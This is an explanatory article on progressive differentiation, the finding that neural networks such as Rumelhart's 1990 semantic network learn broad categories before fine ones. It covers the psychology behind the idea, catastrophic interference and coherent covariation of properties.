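# Progressive differentiation: how neural networks learn broad categories before fine ones

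## Before 1990: stored hierarchies, children's categories and learned representations

Progressive differentiation is an order of learning in which a learner separates broad categories first, then narrower ones, and individual items last. Researchers use the term for both children and artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Early in training, a network that learns facts about living things often responds differently to plants and animals but almost identically to birds and fish. It separates birds from fish later, and robins from canaries later still. The best-known example is a small network that the psychologist David Rumelhart published in 1990. Other psychologists used it as a model of how children's concepts develop, which drew objections. Theorists later worked out mathematically why this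 order arises in a simplified class of networks, and researchers have since looked for it in image and language models.

The work grew out of a question about human memory, namely how people know things that nobody has told them. Hardly anyone has heard the sentence "a canary can grow", yet adults immediately recognize it as true. An influential answer from the 1960s was that the mind stores a tree of categories and infers such facts by following its branches. By the 1980s, a rival answer was that the mind stores no tree and infers that a canary can grow from its resemblance to other things that grow.

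Both sides use the same words for the levels of such a tree. *Animal* and *plant* are global or superordinate categories, *bird*, *fish* and *tree* are basic-level categories, and *canary*, *salmon* and *oak* are subordinate categories.

### A tree of stored facts

Ross Quillian, an early AI researcher, proposed the tree in 1968 as part of a model of human memory. The model stores each concept as a node and joins the nodes with labelled links. An "ISA" link runs from *canary* to *bird*, from *bird* to *animal* and from *animal* to *living thing*. Other links attach properties: a canary CAN sing, a bird HAS wings, an animal HAS skin, a living thing CAN grow. The model's first test, according to a summary of Quillian's chapter by Davies (1998), was to compare and contrast the meanings of two English words.

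To answer "can a canary grow?", the model first checks the properties stored at *canary*, which are only "sing" and "yellow". It then moves up to *bird*, which has feathers and wings and can fly, then to *animal*, which has skin and can move, and then to *living thing*, where it finds "grow". The canary inherits the property from this node, three links above it.

The scheme is appealing because it stores shared properties only once. *Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2003) reproduces a version of the tree with eight items at the bottom: pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. This tree stores "can grow" once instead of eight times, and "has skin" once instead of four times. Someone who learns that a mahi-mahi is a fish needs only one new link to know that it has gills. Exceptions are stored lower in the tree, where a note at *penguin* that penguins do not fly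 overrides the general rule at *bird*.

In 1969 Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins used the tree to predict how quickly people confirm facts. If climbing a link takes time, people should confirm "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary has skin", because the fact about skin is stored two links up. Their first experiments found this, but later ones gave the prediction less support. Speed also depends on how typical an item is of its category, how often people meet the property, and how strongly the property goes together with others. When experimenters control for such factors, the advantage of specific facts can vanish. Some results contradicted the tree's predictions. For example, people confirm that a chicken is an animal faster than they confirm that it is a bird, although *bird* is the nearer node.

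Researchers running such tests cannot control what people have already learned about familiar animals such as chickens. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012), in *Semantic Memory Redux*, therefore taught people invented hierarchies. One experiment left the hierarchy implicit in the properties of coloured shapes (every brown object was large, for example), another taught nested categories of artificial bugs, and a third taught a tree of new categories. Answer times did not follow the hierarchy in any of these experiments. The expected pattern appeared only in a fourth, in which people memorised pairs of category names. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people can store a hierarchy and reason over it, but find this hard and avoid it where they can. They also acknowledged that people may process recently learned material differently from concepts they have known since childhood, so the result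 does not fully settle how people think about familiar categories such as birds.

A competing account from the 1970s described each concept as a list of features, with no links between categories. On this view, a person judges that an Airedale is an animal by checking whether the features of animals (they move, breathe and reproduce) are among the features of Airedales. The hierarchy exists only in the overlap of the lists, since more things share the features of animals than the features of terriers.

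Quillian's model also doesn't explain how the tree is built. Something has to decide which categories get a node. In *Semantics Without Categorization*, Rogers and McClelland ask how a memory system could "know" to store a summary of dogs but not of things that are either blue or orange. Something also has to decide where to store each property. Most plants have leaves but a pine has needles, so storing "has leaves" at *plant* requires an exception, while storing it at each species gives up the saving in storage that made the tree attractive.

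### Children's distinctions and patients' losses

Evidence conflicted on which categories people acquire first. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found in 1976 that adults naming pictures freely tend to use the basic-level word, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin", and that they sort typical objects fastest and most accurately at that level. Children also learn basic-level names before more general or more specific ones, which suggests that categories in the middle of the hierarchy come first.

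Frank Keil's work with children, published in 1979, suggested that they learn the top of the category hierarchy first. He asked children from kindergarten to sixth grade whether statements were silly, rather than whether they were true. The statements included a pig being sorry and a rock being an hour long. "The rock is not an hour long" is as odd as "the rock is an hour long", because rocks are not the kind of thing that has a duration. When a child rejected both a statement and its negation, Keil inferred that the child thought the predicate could not sensibly apply to the noun. He put nouns that could take the same predicates on the same branch of a diagram, which he called a predicability tree.

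Rogers and McClelland reproduce the trees of four children. The kindergartner's tree has only three groups: man and pig; recess, flower, chair and milk; and secret alone. This child accepted that a recess, like a chair, might be heavy. In the sixth-grader's tree, the man, pig, flower, house, milk, television show and secret all have separate places. Older children's trees have more branches, and the broad divisions appear before the narrow ones.

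The trees come from four different children, so they show a difference between ages rather than a change in one child's concepts. They also rest on judgements about sentences, some of them strange, and a five-year-old may misunderstand what "silly" covers. The divisions Keil studied, between living things, objects and events, are broader than the one between birds and fish. Still, the order is hard to reconcile with Rosch's unless naming a thing and knowing what kind of thing it is develop on different schedules.

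In 1975 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described patients with a progressive disease, now known as semantic dementia, who lost specific knowledge before general knowledge. They could often still confirm that a canary has skin when they could no longer reliably say whether it can sing. She proposed that memory activates the top of the tree first, and that children also acquire the top first. This kept Quillian's tree but reversed the order of his search, since his model reaches the facts stored at *canary* first.

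### Units, weights and errors

Quillian's network is a diagram of statements, in which each node stands for a concept that a person could name. A neural network has nodes too, but a single one need not stand for anything nameable. Each node, or unit, holds a number, its activation, usually between 0 and 1. Each connection between two units has a weight, a positive or negative number. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight on the connection, and adds up the products to get a total input *x*. It then squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the function

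y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A total input of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, an input of 2 gives about 0.88, and an input of −2 gives about 0.12.

The units form layers. The modeller sets the input layer to represent a question and reads the answer from the output layer. One or more hidden layers lie between these two layers, and the modeller does not set their activations directly. The pattern of activation across a hidden layer is the network's internal representation of the input. For a given input, this pattern depends entirely on the weights.

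Such a network can represent a thing in two ways. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes a local scheme as one that uses one unit for each entity. It is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. In a distributed scheme, a thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things. Distributed patterns can be more or less alike, but in a local scheme the "canary" unit is no closer to the "robin" unit than to the "oak" unit.

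A network learns by changing its weights. It begins with small random weights and produces poor answers, which a procedure compares with the correct ones. The usual measure of error is half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired activations, taken over all output units and all examples. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed how to lower this error by repeatedly making small adjustments to weights throughout the network, including those that lead into hidden units.

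The training data don't specify what a hidden unit should do, so back-propagation derives its error signal from those of the output units. If an output unit has activation 0.5 and should have 1, its error signal is the shortfall, 0.5, times y(1 − y), where y is the unit's activation. This factor reflects how sensitive the unit is to its input. Here it is 0.25, so the error signal is 0.125. The weight from a hidden unit to this output unit changes by the error signal times the hidden unit's activation times a small learning rate. With an activation of 0.8 and a rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.01. If the weight between the two units is 0.2, the hidden unit receives 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.025 from this output. The hidden unit's error signal is the sum of what it receives from all the outputs, multiplied by its own sensitivity factor, and the weights that feed it change by the same rule. An epoch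 is one pass through all the training examples, and training usually takes hundreds of epochs.

When training starts, all the weights are small, so hidden units receive only weak error signals and every input produces nearly the same hidden pattern. Because items share weights, a change that improves the answer for one item also alters the answers for all items with similar patterns.

### Similarity in place of links

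Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, used that sharing in a 1981 model, before back-propagation was available. The model stored three-part propositions, such as *canary* – *can* – *fly*, with a separate group of units for each part. It represented each concept as a pattern of features across its group, and it could fill in the third part of a proposition from the other two. Rogers and McClelland call it the earliest source they know of in which concepts inherit properties through similarity rather than by following links.

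If the patterns for *canary* and *robin* share most of their active units, the weights that lead from *canary* and *can* to *fly* will also lead from *robin* and *can* to *fly*. The network has no separate *bird* node to consult. The units that birds share represent what they have in common, and the units that a penguin does not share with the others can account for its inability to fly.

But Hinton had chosen the patterns by hand. He gave canary and robin similar patterns, and the network's inferences depended on that similarity. Quillian's tree had much the same limitation, because the theorist supplied its categories.

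*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used back-propagation to train a network that had to find its own patterns for representing concepts. The network learned about two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, in which every English person had an Italian counterpart in the same position. Twelve relationships, such as father, wife, aunt and nephew, gave 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt ?".

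The input layer had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. This local coding was chosen to make every pair of people equally dissimilar in the input. The 24 person units fed 6 hidden units, and the 12 relationship units fed 6 others. A central layer of 12 units combined the two patterns, and a further layer of 6 led to 24 output units, one for each possible answer. With only 6 units to encode 24 people, the network had to represent people by features that were useful across many facts.

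Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 epochs, then examined the weights from the person units. One hidden unit mainly separated English from Italian people. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. No training fact mentioned nationality, generation or branch. The other hidden units largely ignored nationality, so their pattern for an English person was nearly the same as for the Italian counterpart. None of the six encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He explained that the relationship words already determine the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the person asked about didn't help.

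These features let the network store a regularity once and use it for many facts. Hinton gives the example of a unit that becomes active when the first person is old and the relationship is between people of the same age, and that then pushes the answer towards old people. Such a unit would also produce a sensible guess about a new person when the network had learned little about her except that she was old.

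The evidence that the network generalised is thin. Hinton trained it twice, from different random weights, and tested it on the four facts he had held back. It got all four right in one run and three in the other, which is well above chance with 24 possible answers, but this was only eight trials. Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, later reported a method that generalised better on a family-relationships task than any published before it. Hinton did not think that the brain runs back-propagation. He also knew of no general theory of how a learner ought to generalise from a set of examples, so he could show sensible behaviour only in particular domains.

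Hinton's 1986 network showed that training can produce useful similarities, but they did not form a taxonomy. Generation cuts across nationality, whereas *canary* falls within *bird* and *bird* within *animal*. Hinton also examined the weights of the finished network, so his analysis did not show the order in which the features had appeared. Rumelhart's 1990 network simplified Hinton's design and was trained on facts from Quillian's tree, but was not given the tree itself. This raised the question of whether a network could acquire a hierarchy that nobody had stored in it.

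## 1990–1995: Rumelhart's network and the order in which it separates eight living things

Rumelhart published his network in 1990 and described it again in 1993 with Peter Todd. According to Rogers and McClelland, in the chapter of their book titled *A PDP Theory of Semantic Cognition*, he wanted to show that back-propagation could capture the content of Quillian's tree in distributed representations, and that the trained network could make the same inferences. (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, the school of modelling the network belongs to.) His claim was about how a memory can hold a hierarchy and did not involve child development. The comparison with children came in 1995, when McClelland and two colleagues reran the network and looked at it partway through training.

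### The network and its facts

Rogers and McClelland later adapted the network for their book, and their version is the simplest to follow. Its input layer has eight item units, for the items at the bottom of Quillian's tree (two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish), and four relation units, for the tree's kinds of link (ISA, is, can and has). Switching on one item unit and one relation unit gives the network a question, such as "canary can". The item units feed a representation layer of eight units. That layer and the relation units feed a larger hidden layer, which feeds 36 attribute units, one for each possible answer. Fifteen of the attributes are names (from *living thing* down to *salmon*), six are qualities such as *big* and *yellow*, five are abilities and ten are parts.

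To ask what a canary can do, the modeller sets the canary unit and the can unit to 1 and the other ten input units to 0. Since only one item unit is active, each representation unit's input from the item layer equals the weight on its connection from canary. The eight resulting activations are the network's representation of a canary. The hidden units combine this pattern with the input from the can unit and pass the result to the attribute units. In a trained network, *grow*, *move*, *fly* and *sing* are then close to 1 and the other 32 attributes close to 0.

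Those 32 include *wings* and *feathers*. Canaries have both, but neither is something a canary can do. The network therefore has to learn both which facts are true of a canary and which of those facts belong with each relation.

| Question | Attribute units that should turn on |
|---|---|
| canary ISA | living thing, animal, bird, canary |
| canary is | living, yellow |
| canary can | grow, move, fly, sing |
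| canary has | skin, wings, feathers |

The relation units bypass the representation layer, so a canary has the same representation for every question. If training on "canary can" changes that representation, the change also affects the network's answers to the other three questions.

As in Hinton's family-tree network, the inputs are locally coded, so they don't show which items are alike. The network can learn this only from the answers it is trained to give. In the training table, canary shares ten of its thirteen attributes with robin, six with salmon and three with oak.

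The modeller did not store a tree in the network but did supply category names through the ISA facts, which train it to answer "bird" for both robin and canary. The items keep the same order of closeness without these facts, since canary still shares seven attributes with robin, four with salmon and two with oak.

A related worry is that one input unit per kind already sorts the world into kinds, since a single "dog" unit lumps all dogs together. Rogers and McClelland tested this by giving a larger network separate input units for five individual dogs and five individual cats. The five cats had identical attributes, and the network learned nearly identical representations for them. It did the same for two of the dogs, Lassie and Laddie, which also had identical attributes. It spread the other dogs further apart because each had at least one distinguishing attribute. So the network separates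 two items only as far as their attributes differ.

Rogers and McClelland also changed what the units mean. In Rumelhart's version, the inputs resemble words in a sentence. He included units for categories as well as for individual kinds, so the network learned answers to "bird can" as well as "canary can". Rogers and McClelland kept only the eight items at the bottom of the tree and treated each item unit as an encounter with the thing itself. The relation unit stands for the situation, in which someone is naming the thing (ISA) or the learner can observe its behaviour (can), appearance (is) or parts (has). The attributes are what the learner should expect to see or hear next. The arithmetic is the same, but the network now models a child learning from experience instead of a store of statements. *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition* uses it to account for how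 infants acquire concepts in their first year.

### Training, with stops to look inside

Eight items and four relations make 32 questions, which Rogers and McClelland presented in a new random order in each epoch. They began with small random weights centred on zero and adjusted them by back-propagation, with a learning rate of 0.1. They made these adjustments after each question rather than after each epoch because they imagine that the brain also makes a small adjustment after each experience. After 3,500 epochs, or 112,000 questions, every attribute unit was within 0.1 of its target on every question.

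They also used a fixed bias of −2, a constant added to a unit's input so that the unit stays mostly off unless other units turn it on. They put the resting activation at about 0.19, but the logistic function gives 0.12 for an input of −2. In the chapter they assign this bias to every unit, but in the appendix they assign it only to the attribute units. The appendix is probably right, because the representation units start with activations around 0.5, as they would with small weights and no bias.

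Hinton had been able to interpret his network one unit at a time, but that works less well here. Rogers and McClelland stress that no single representation unit stands for a property such as having wings. The meaning lies in how similar the whole pattern for one item is to the whole pattern for another. They therefore stopped training at several points, switched on the eight item units one at a time, and recorded the activations of the eight representation units. Each stop gives a table of 64 numbers, eight for each item.

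At epoch 50, the eight patterns were nearly the same. At epoch 100, the patterns for the four animals resembled one another and differed from those for the four plants. By epoch 150, the patterns for rose and daisy were similar but distinguishable, and both differed clearly from those for pine and oak.

To check this impression, Rogers and McClelland measured the Euclidean distance between the patterns for each pair of items. If *a* and *b* are the patterns for two items, the distance is

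d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₈ − b₈)²]

Two items are 0.28 apart if their activations differ by 0.1 on every unit, and 1.41 apart if they differ by 0.5. Hierarchical clustering then turns the distances into a tree. It joins the two closest items into a group, treats the group as a single item, and repeats this until everything is in one group. The height of each join shows how far apart its two branches were.

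This procedure produces a tree even from random numbers, so the important things are the heights and whether the groups make sense. At epoch 50 the tree was very flat and its groups were weak and random. At epoch 100 all the plants fell under one branch and all the animals under the other, but the finer groups were still wrong, with oak joined to rose instead of pine. At epoch 150 the tree matched Quillian's: trees, flowers, birds and fish each formed a pair, and the pairs joined into plants and animals.

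Rogers and McClelland also plotted the whole course of learning. They took snapshots at ten equally spaced points in the first 1,500 epochs, which gave 80 patterns (eight items at ten times), each a point in eight-dimensional space. They calculated the distance between every pair of patterns, then used multidimensional scaling to place all 80 points on a flat page so that the distances between them matched the original distances as closely as possible. A line through an item's ten points traces its path during training.

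The paths begin bunched together in the middle and divide into a plant cluster and an animal cluster. These clusters split into smaller ones, and finally the individual items move apart. Each level of the hierarchy largely finishes separating before the next one starts, so the items take indirect paths to their final positions. This order comes from how sets of properties occur together across items, as the next section explains.

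The two-dimensional plot distorts some of the distances in the original eight dimensions. Its snapshots are also about 150 epochs apart, whereas the cluster trees show the plant–animal split and the complete hierarchy within 50 epochs of each other. The cluster trees are therefore better evidence for the order of the early splits. The paths are more useful for showing how far the items continue to separate after the hierarchy is in place.

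McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, had found the same order with somewhat different settings. They used Rumelhart's own training files, which had fifteen input concepts, started from weights between −0.5 and 0.5, and set the targets at 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. Their network took longer. At epoch 25 the clustering was essentially random, with oak joined to canary. At epoch 200 plants and animals were well separated, but pine was still grouped with daisy. The full hierarchy was in place at epoch 500.

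The epoch numbers mean little, since they depend on choices such as the starting weights. The order was the same in both versions, and Rogers and McClelland cite similar results from other researchers who used other training sets. They claim this order only for training facts that are hierarchical, and they acknowledge that eight things are too few to address much of the evidence about children.

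### The comparison with Keil's children

McClelland and colleagues pointed out that the network's progress from coarse to fine distinctions mirrors the way Keil's predicability trees gain branches with age. They offered the network as a starting point for explaining conceptual development through experience. If gradual learning from examples can produce distinctions that nobody built in, psychologists have to reconsider which distinctions must be innate.

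Keil's findings resemble the network's learning only in that both move from broad distinctions to narrow ones. His divisions were broader than any the network learns, since it learns only about living things. They also concerned what one can sensibly say of a thing, while the network learns what is true of it. And his data don't follow a single learner continuously, as the network's record does. McClelland and colleagues had shown that slow learning can produce this order, but not whether children's concepts change for the same reason.

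### New facts and old ones

The comparison with Keil was a small part of a paper about memory. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and to the regions around it leaves people unable to form many new memories. It also erases recent memories while sparing old ones, and in severe cases the loss reaches back 15 years or more. McClelland and colleagues wanted to know why the brain would first store a memory in one place and then take years to establish it in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. They found a possible answer in Rumelhart's network, which learns some new things easily but loses some of what it already knows when it learns others quickly.

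In an experiment very similar to one Rumelhart had done, McClelland and colleagues added a unit for *sparrow* to the trained network and taught it only the answer to "sparrow ISA", mixing this question in with the rest of the training set. The network learned a representation of the sparrow close to those of robin and canary. Without any training on the other three questions about sparrows, it answered correctly where robin and canary agree, as on flying and feathers. Where they disagree, as on colour, the activations were a compromise between the two.

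A penguin is harder, because it is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. After the network's 500 epochs of training, McClelland and colleagues taught it about penguins in two ways, with the same learning rate. In focused learning, they presented only the penguin facts, over and over. In interleaved learning, they mixed the penguin facts into the training set, among questions about all the other living things. They measured performance by adding up the absolute differences between the actual and correct activations of the output units.

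Focused learning was much faster, but it damaged what the network had already learned. As the network learned that a penguin can swim and cannot fly, it began to give the same answer for all animals and, to a lesser extent, for plants. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish can do everything a penguin can, but its answers about birds became much worse.

This damage comes from the same sharing that makes the sparrow easy to learn. A penguin's representation must resemble a robin's if the network is to treat it as a bird, so the two activate many of the same hidden units. Each time the penguin facts lower the weights from those units to *fly*, they also lower the activation of *fly* for the robin. In interleaved learning, the network soon trains on the robin again, which pushes the weights back. Only changes that suit both birds last, and these gradually make the penguin's representation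 distinct from the robin's. Interleaved learning took many more presentations of the penguin facts, but it caused hardly any interference.

Psychologists call the destructive version catastrophic interference. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named it in 1989 after running an experiment based on a standard test of human memory. People learn a list of word pairs, such as *locomotive–dishtowel*, and then a second list that gives the same first words new partners, such as *locomotive–banana*. They forget some of the first list but can still recall more than half of it once their learning of the second has levelled off. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost almost all of the first list before it got a single pair of the second list right. Teaching Rumelhart's network about the penguin did less damage than that, though far more than it did under interleaved learning.

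Giving each item a representation that overlaps less with the others reduces interference, but what the network learns about robins would then no longer carry over to sparrows. McClelland and colleagues concluded that a single system cannot both learn new facts quickly and discover the structure that many facts share. They proposed that the brain has two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, in patterns that overlap little, and later reinstates them in the neocortex, a few at a time among other experiences. The neocortex changes only slightly each time, much as the network does in interleaved learning.

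Part of their argument for slow learning does not depend on this network. Suppose that a weight *w* should come to equal the average of some quantity *x* that varies from one experience to the next, and that each experience changes it by

Δw = ε(x − w)

where ε is the learning rate. If ε is 1, the weight simply equals the latest *x*, and everything before it is lost. If ε is 0.1, the latest experience contributes 10 per cent of the weight's value, the one before it 9 per cent, the one before that 8.1 per cent, and so on. The smaller the learning rate, the more past experience the weight reflects, and the closer it can come to the true average. (In their example, *x* is the product of the activations of the two units that the weight connects.) In a network with several layers, small steps are necessary for another reason too. The best change to one weight depends on the current values of the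 others, so a large change to all of them at once can undo its own benefit.

The network learns slowly, but children can use a new fact as soon as they hear it. Rogers and McClelland accounted for this by letting the network interpret a new thing without changing its weights. Suppose a child who knows the eight items sees a sparrow and hears that it is a bird. The procedure starts with a neutral pattern on the representation units, switches on ISA, and compares the activation of *bird* with 1. Back-propagation then uses the error to adjust the activations of the representation units instead of the weights. After several rounds, the resulting pattern activates *bird*. Combined with *can* or *has*, the same pattern lets the network infer that the sparrow flies and has feathers. In their theory, the neocortex produces the interpretation, and the hippocampus stores it until slow learning can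 build it into the weights.

According to the 1995 theory, the brain has to avoid fast learning in the neocortex. McClelland (2013) revised this in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, allowing the neocortex to learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. On that view, the neocortex could learn a fact about a typical bird such as the sparrow without years of gradual learning, but it might need those years to learn how a penguin differs from typical birds.

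## Why broad distinctions come first: coherent covariation of properties

Rumelhart's network sees its training examples in random order, so their order cannot explain why it learns broad distinctions among living things before fine ones. Rogers and McClelland attribute this to properties that occur together in the training facts. Wings, feathers, flight and the name *bird* all occur in the robin and the canary and in no other item. Skin, movement and the name *animal* occur in all four animals and in no plant. They call this tendency of properties to occur together coherent covariation. Their explanation has to cover both the forward weights, which lead from the representation layer towards the attribute units, and the weights from the item units to the representation layer.

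### One pattern for everything

At the start of training, small random weights give all eight items nearly the same pattern on the representation units, so the network's outputs for the canary are nearly the same as for the oak. The squared error is smallest when the shared output for each attribute equals the proportion of items that have it. Two of the eight items have wings, so the best shared output for wings is 0.25. Rogers and McClelland, with three colleagues, later interpreted the network's intermediate activations in this way, as reasonable guesses for a learner that cannot yet tell certain things apart.

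The best guess about the canary changes as its pattern becomes less widely shared:

| Attribute | Canary shares its pattern with all items | With the other animals | With the robin | With nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| can move | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| has wings | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| is yellow | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| can sing | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The network's output can be correct only where the best guess is 1. The network can learn that a canary grows before it distinguishes any items from one another, but it cannot fully learn that a canary has wings until it distinguishes birds from fish.

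The network learns the attributes that all eight items share (*grow*, *living* and *living thing*) fastest, but they hardly affect its representations. Errors on these attributes push the representations of all the items in almost the same direction, and little error remains once the network answers correctly. Rogers and McClelland saw a possible advantage in starting from undifferentiated representations. Very young infants seem to know that objects are bounded, fall when unsupported and do not vanish and reappear, and psychologists have often taken this knowledge to be innate. If infants begin by representing all objects alike, they might instead learn such universal facts very quickly. The network makes this plausible but does not test it, since its training facts include nothing about falling or vanishing.

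### The first weight changes

Rogers and McClelland follow the oak, the pine, the daisy and the salmon to show how the network starts to separate plants from animals. At first the network produces nearly the same meaningless output for all four, so any two of them have nearly the same error on the attributes where their correct values agree. The oak and the pine differ on only 4 of the 36 attributes: their two names, *green* and *leaves*. The oak and the daisy differ on 10, and the salmon differs from each of the three plants on 17.

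Back-propagation converts these errors into changes to the weights that leave each item unit. The changes for the oak and the pine are very similar, and those for the daisy are fairly similar to both. The changes for the salmon point in a different direction. The weights for the rose change much as they do for the other plants, and those for the other animals change much as they do for the salmon. On the next pass through the items, the plants still have similar patterns, but these have begun to diverge from the patterns for the animals.

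Rogers and McClelland point out that this doesn't explain why the network learns so little about narrower groups in the meantime. The canary and the salmon differ on 13 attributes, not many fewer than the 18 for the canary and the oak. If only differences in the correct answers mattered, the birds and the fish should also start to separate at once, and each item should move in a roughly straight line towards its final position. Instead, the recorded paths run together for a while and then branch.

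### Corrections that cancel

Suppose the network has separated the animals from the plants but still gives all four animals the same pattern, and its outputs for *move* and *fly* are both 0.5. All four animals can move, so the error on *move* is +0.5 for each of them. The robin and the canary can fly but the sunfish and the salmon cannot, so the error on *fly* is +0.5 for the two birds and −0.5 for the two fish.

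With the numbers from the earlier example of back-propagation, an error of +0.5 raises the weight from a hidden unit to the attribute unit by 0.01. Over one epoch, the changes are:

| Animal | Change to the weight to *move* | Change to the weight to *fly* |
|---|---|---|
| robin | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| canary | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| sunfish | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| salmon | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Total | +0.04 | 0 |

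The network therefore makes steady progress on *move* and none on *fly*, although it trains on both equally often. In practice the changes are a little less regular, because each one slightly alters the output for the next question. More generally, when several items share a representation, the network learns the properties they have in common faster than those that distinguish them.

In the book, the weights change after every question, so the weight to *fly* goes up for the canary and down again for the salmon. In a separate chapter on infants, Rogers and McClelland describe a version in which the errors on all the questions are added up and the weights change once per epoch, so the opposing corrections cancel before any weight changes. Both versions separate plants from animals first, which suggests that the order does not depend on when the weights are updated. But both accounts give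 the same landmarks at epochs 50, 100 and 150, including the mistaken grouping of the oak with the rose. Two runs from different random weights would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the chapter may not be independent evidence.

### Why some errors barely reach the representations

Cancellation explains why the forward weights do not learn about flying while the animals share a pattern, but not why the animals keep sharing one. The canary and the salmon each have their own item unit, with its own weights into the representation layer, so the error on *fly* could change the canary's weights in one direction and the salmon's in the other.

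This is because an error on an attribute reaches the representation layer only through the forward weights, and a small weight passes back little of it. For simplicity, suppose there is no hidden layer between the representation and attribute units. Suppose also that the weight from a representation unit to *move* has grown to 1, while the weight to *fly*, after repeated rises and falls, is still only 0.05. If both outputs for the canary are 0.5 and should be 1, both have an error signal of 0.125. The representation unit receives 0.125 from *move* but only about 0.006 from *fly*. The canary's representation therefore changes mostly in response to the error on *move*, although the network is equally wrong about *fly*.

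The small signals from *fly* still accumulate. The signal is negative for the salmon, so the patterns for the canary and the salmon slowly move apart. Once they differ even slightly, some representation units are more active for birds than for fish, and for those units the corrections to *fly* no longer cancel completely. The weights from those units to *fly* grow, so more of the error on *fly* reaches the representation layer and separates the patterns further. Because the weights and the separation increase each other, the birds and the fish stay close together for a long time and then separate quickly. Theorists later described this feedback exactly for a simpler kind of network.

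The same process repeats at each level. According to the infant chapter, each new set of properties becomes coherent only after the network has made the previous split. While all the animals share a pattern, the corrections for flying oppose one another. Once the birds have their own pattern, the corrections for the robin and the canary point the same way for flying but still oppose one another for singing, so the network has to separate the two birds before it can learn which one sings.

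To check this, Rogers and McClelland tracked the canary through training. They measured the average error signal that reached the representation layer from three groups of attributes: those that distinguish plants from animals, birds from fish, and the canary from the robin. They also measured the distances between the corresponding representations. As the network began to separate plants from animals, the signal from attributes such as *move* was much stronger than the signals from attributes such as *fly* and *sing*. The stronger signal faded as the network learned to answer correctly, because correct answers produce no error.

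These measurements follow a single item in one small network, and they show only that the signals and the splits coincide. But the causal argument is stronger, because the back-propagation rule itself multiplies each error by the forward weight.

### Frequent properties and coherent ones

A simpler explanation would be that the network learns the most frequent properties first. Four items move, two have wings and only one sings, so frequency would also predict the observed order. To distinguish the two explanations, we need a frequent property that does not go together with others.

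The colour yellow is true of the canary, the daisy and the sunfish, whereas only the robin and the canary have wings. Rogers and McClelland found that the activation of *yellow* for the canary rose well after that of *wings*, and at about the same time as that of *sing*, which is true of the canary alone. If frequency determined the order, the network would have learned that the canary is yellow before it learned that the canary has wings.

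The difference follows from the table of best guesses. Separating the birds from the fish raises the best guess for *wings* from 0.5 to 1, because both birds have wings. The best guess for *yellow* stays at 0.5 because only one of the two birds is yellow, and it reaches 1 only when the canary has a pattern of its own. The network also learns about wings more easily because the animals with wings also have feathers, fly and are called *bird*. These shared properties push the robin and the canary towards a common pattern, so what the network learns about one bird carries over to the other.

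Frequency had a small effect on how strongly the network activated an attribute compared with others at the same level of the hierarchy, but it didn't affect when the network mastered the attribute. One comparison between two properties, in a tiny set of facts, can't show how large a frequency gap coherence could overcome. But the network learned the less frequent property first, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

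### Measuring the structure of the facts

The training facts can also predict the order without any network. Rogers and McClelland began with the covariance of every pair of attributes, a measure of how much more often two attributes occur together than their separate frequencies would suggest:

cov(a, b) = (share of items with both) − (share with a) × (share with b)

Four of the eight items move, and the same four have skin, so the covariance of *move* and *skin* is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. No item both moves and has roots, so the covariance of *move* and *roots* is −0.25. The covariance is about 0.19 for *wings* and *feathers*, about −0.06 for *wings* and *gills*, and only 0.03 for *wings* and *yellow*. *Grow* never varies, so its covariance with every other attribute is zero. The attributes that distinguish plants from animals therefore have the strongest covariances with one another, both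 positive and negative, and the network learns to use these attributes first.

The network's weights respond to whole sets of properties, so looking only at pairs gives an incomplete picture. Skin and movement matter so much because both also go with the name *animal*, both go to some extent with the properties of birds and of fish, and neither ever occurs with the properties of plants. Two properties that were perfectly correlated with each other but not systematically related to any others would have little influence on the representations. Rogers and McClelland say that psychologists studying categories had mostly looked at pairs of correlated properties, and that they knew of only one, Dorrit Billman, who had paid attention to larger sets.

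They used eigenvectors to extract such sets from the covariances. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers whose direction does not change when the matrix multiplies it. Here it gives each attribute one number, called a weighting. When the leading eigenvector is suitably scaled, the products of its weightings match the covariances as closely as any single set of weightings can. For the eight items, *move* gets about 0.5, *roots* about −0.5, and *wings*, *feathers* and *gills* about 0.25 each. Multiplying the weightings for *move* and *roots* gives −0.25, which is their covariance.

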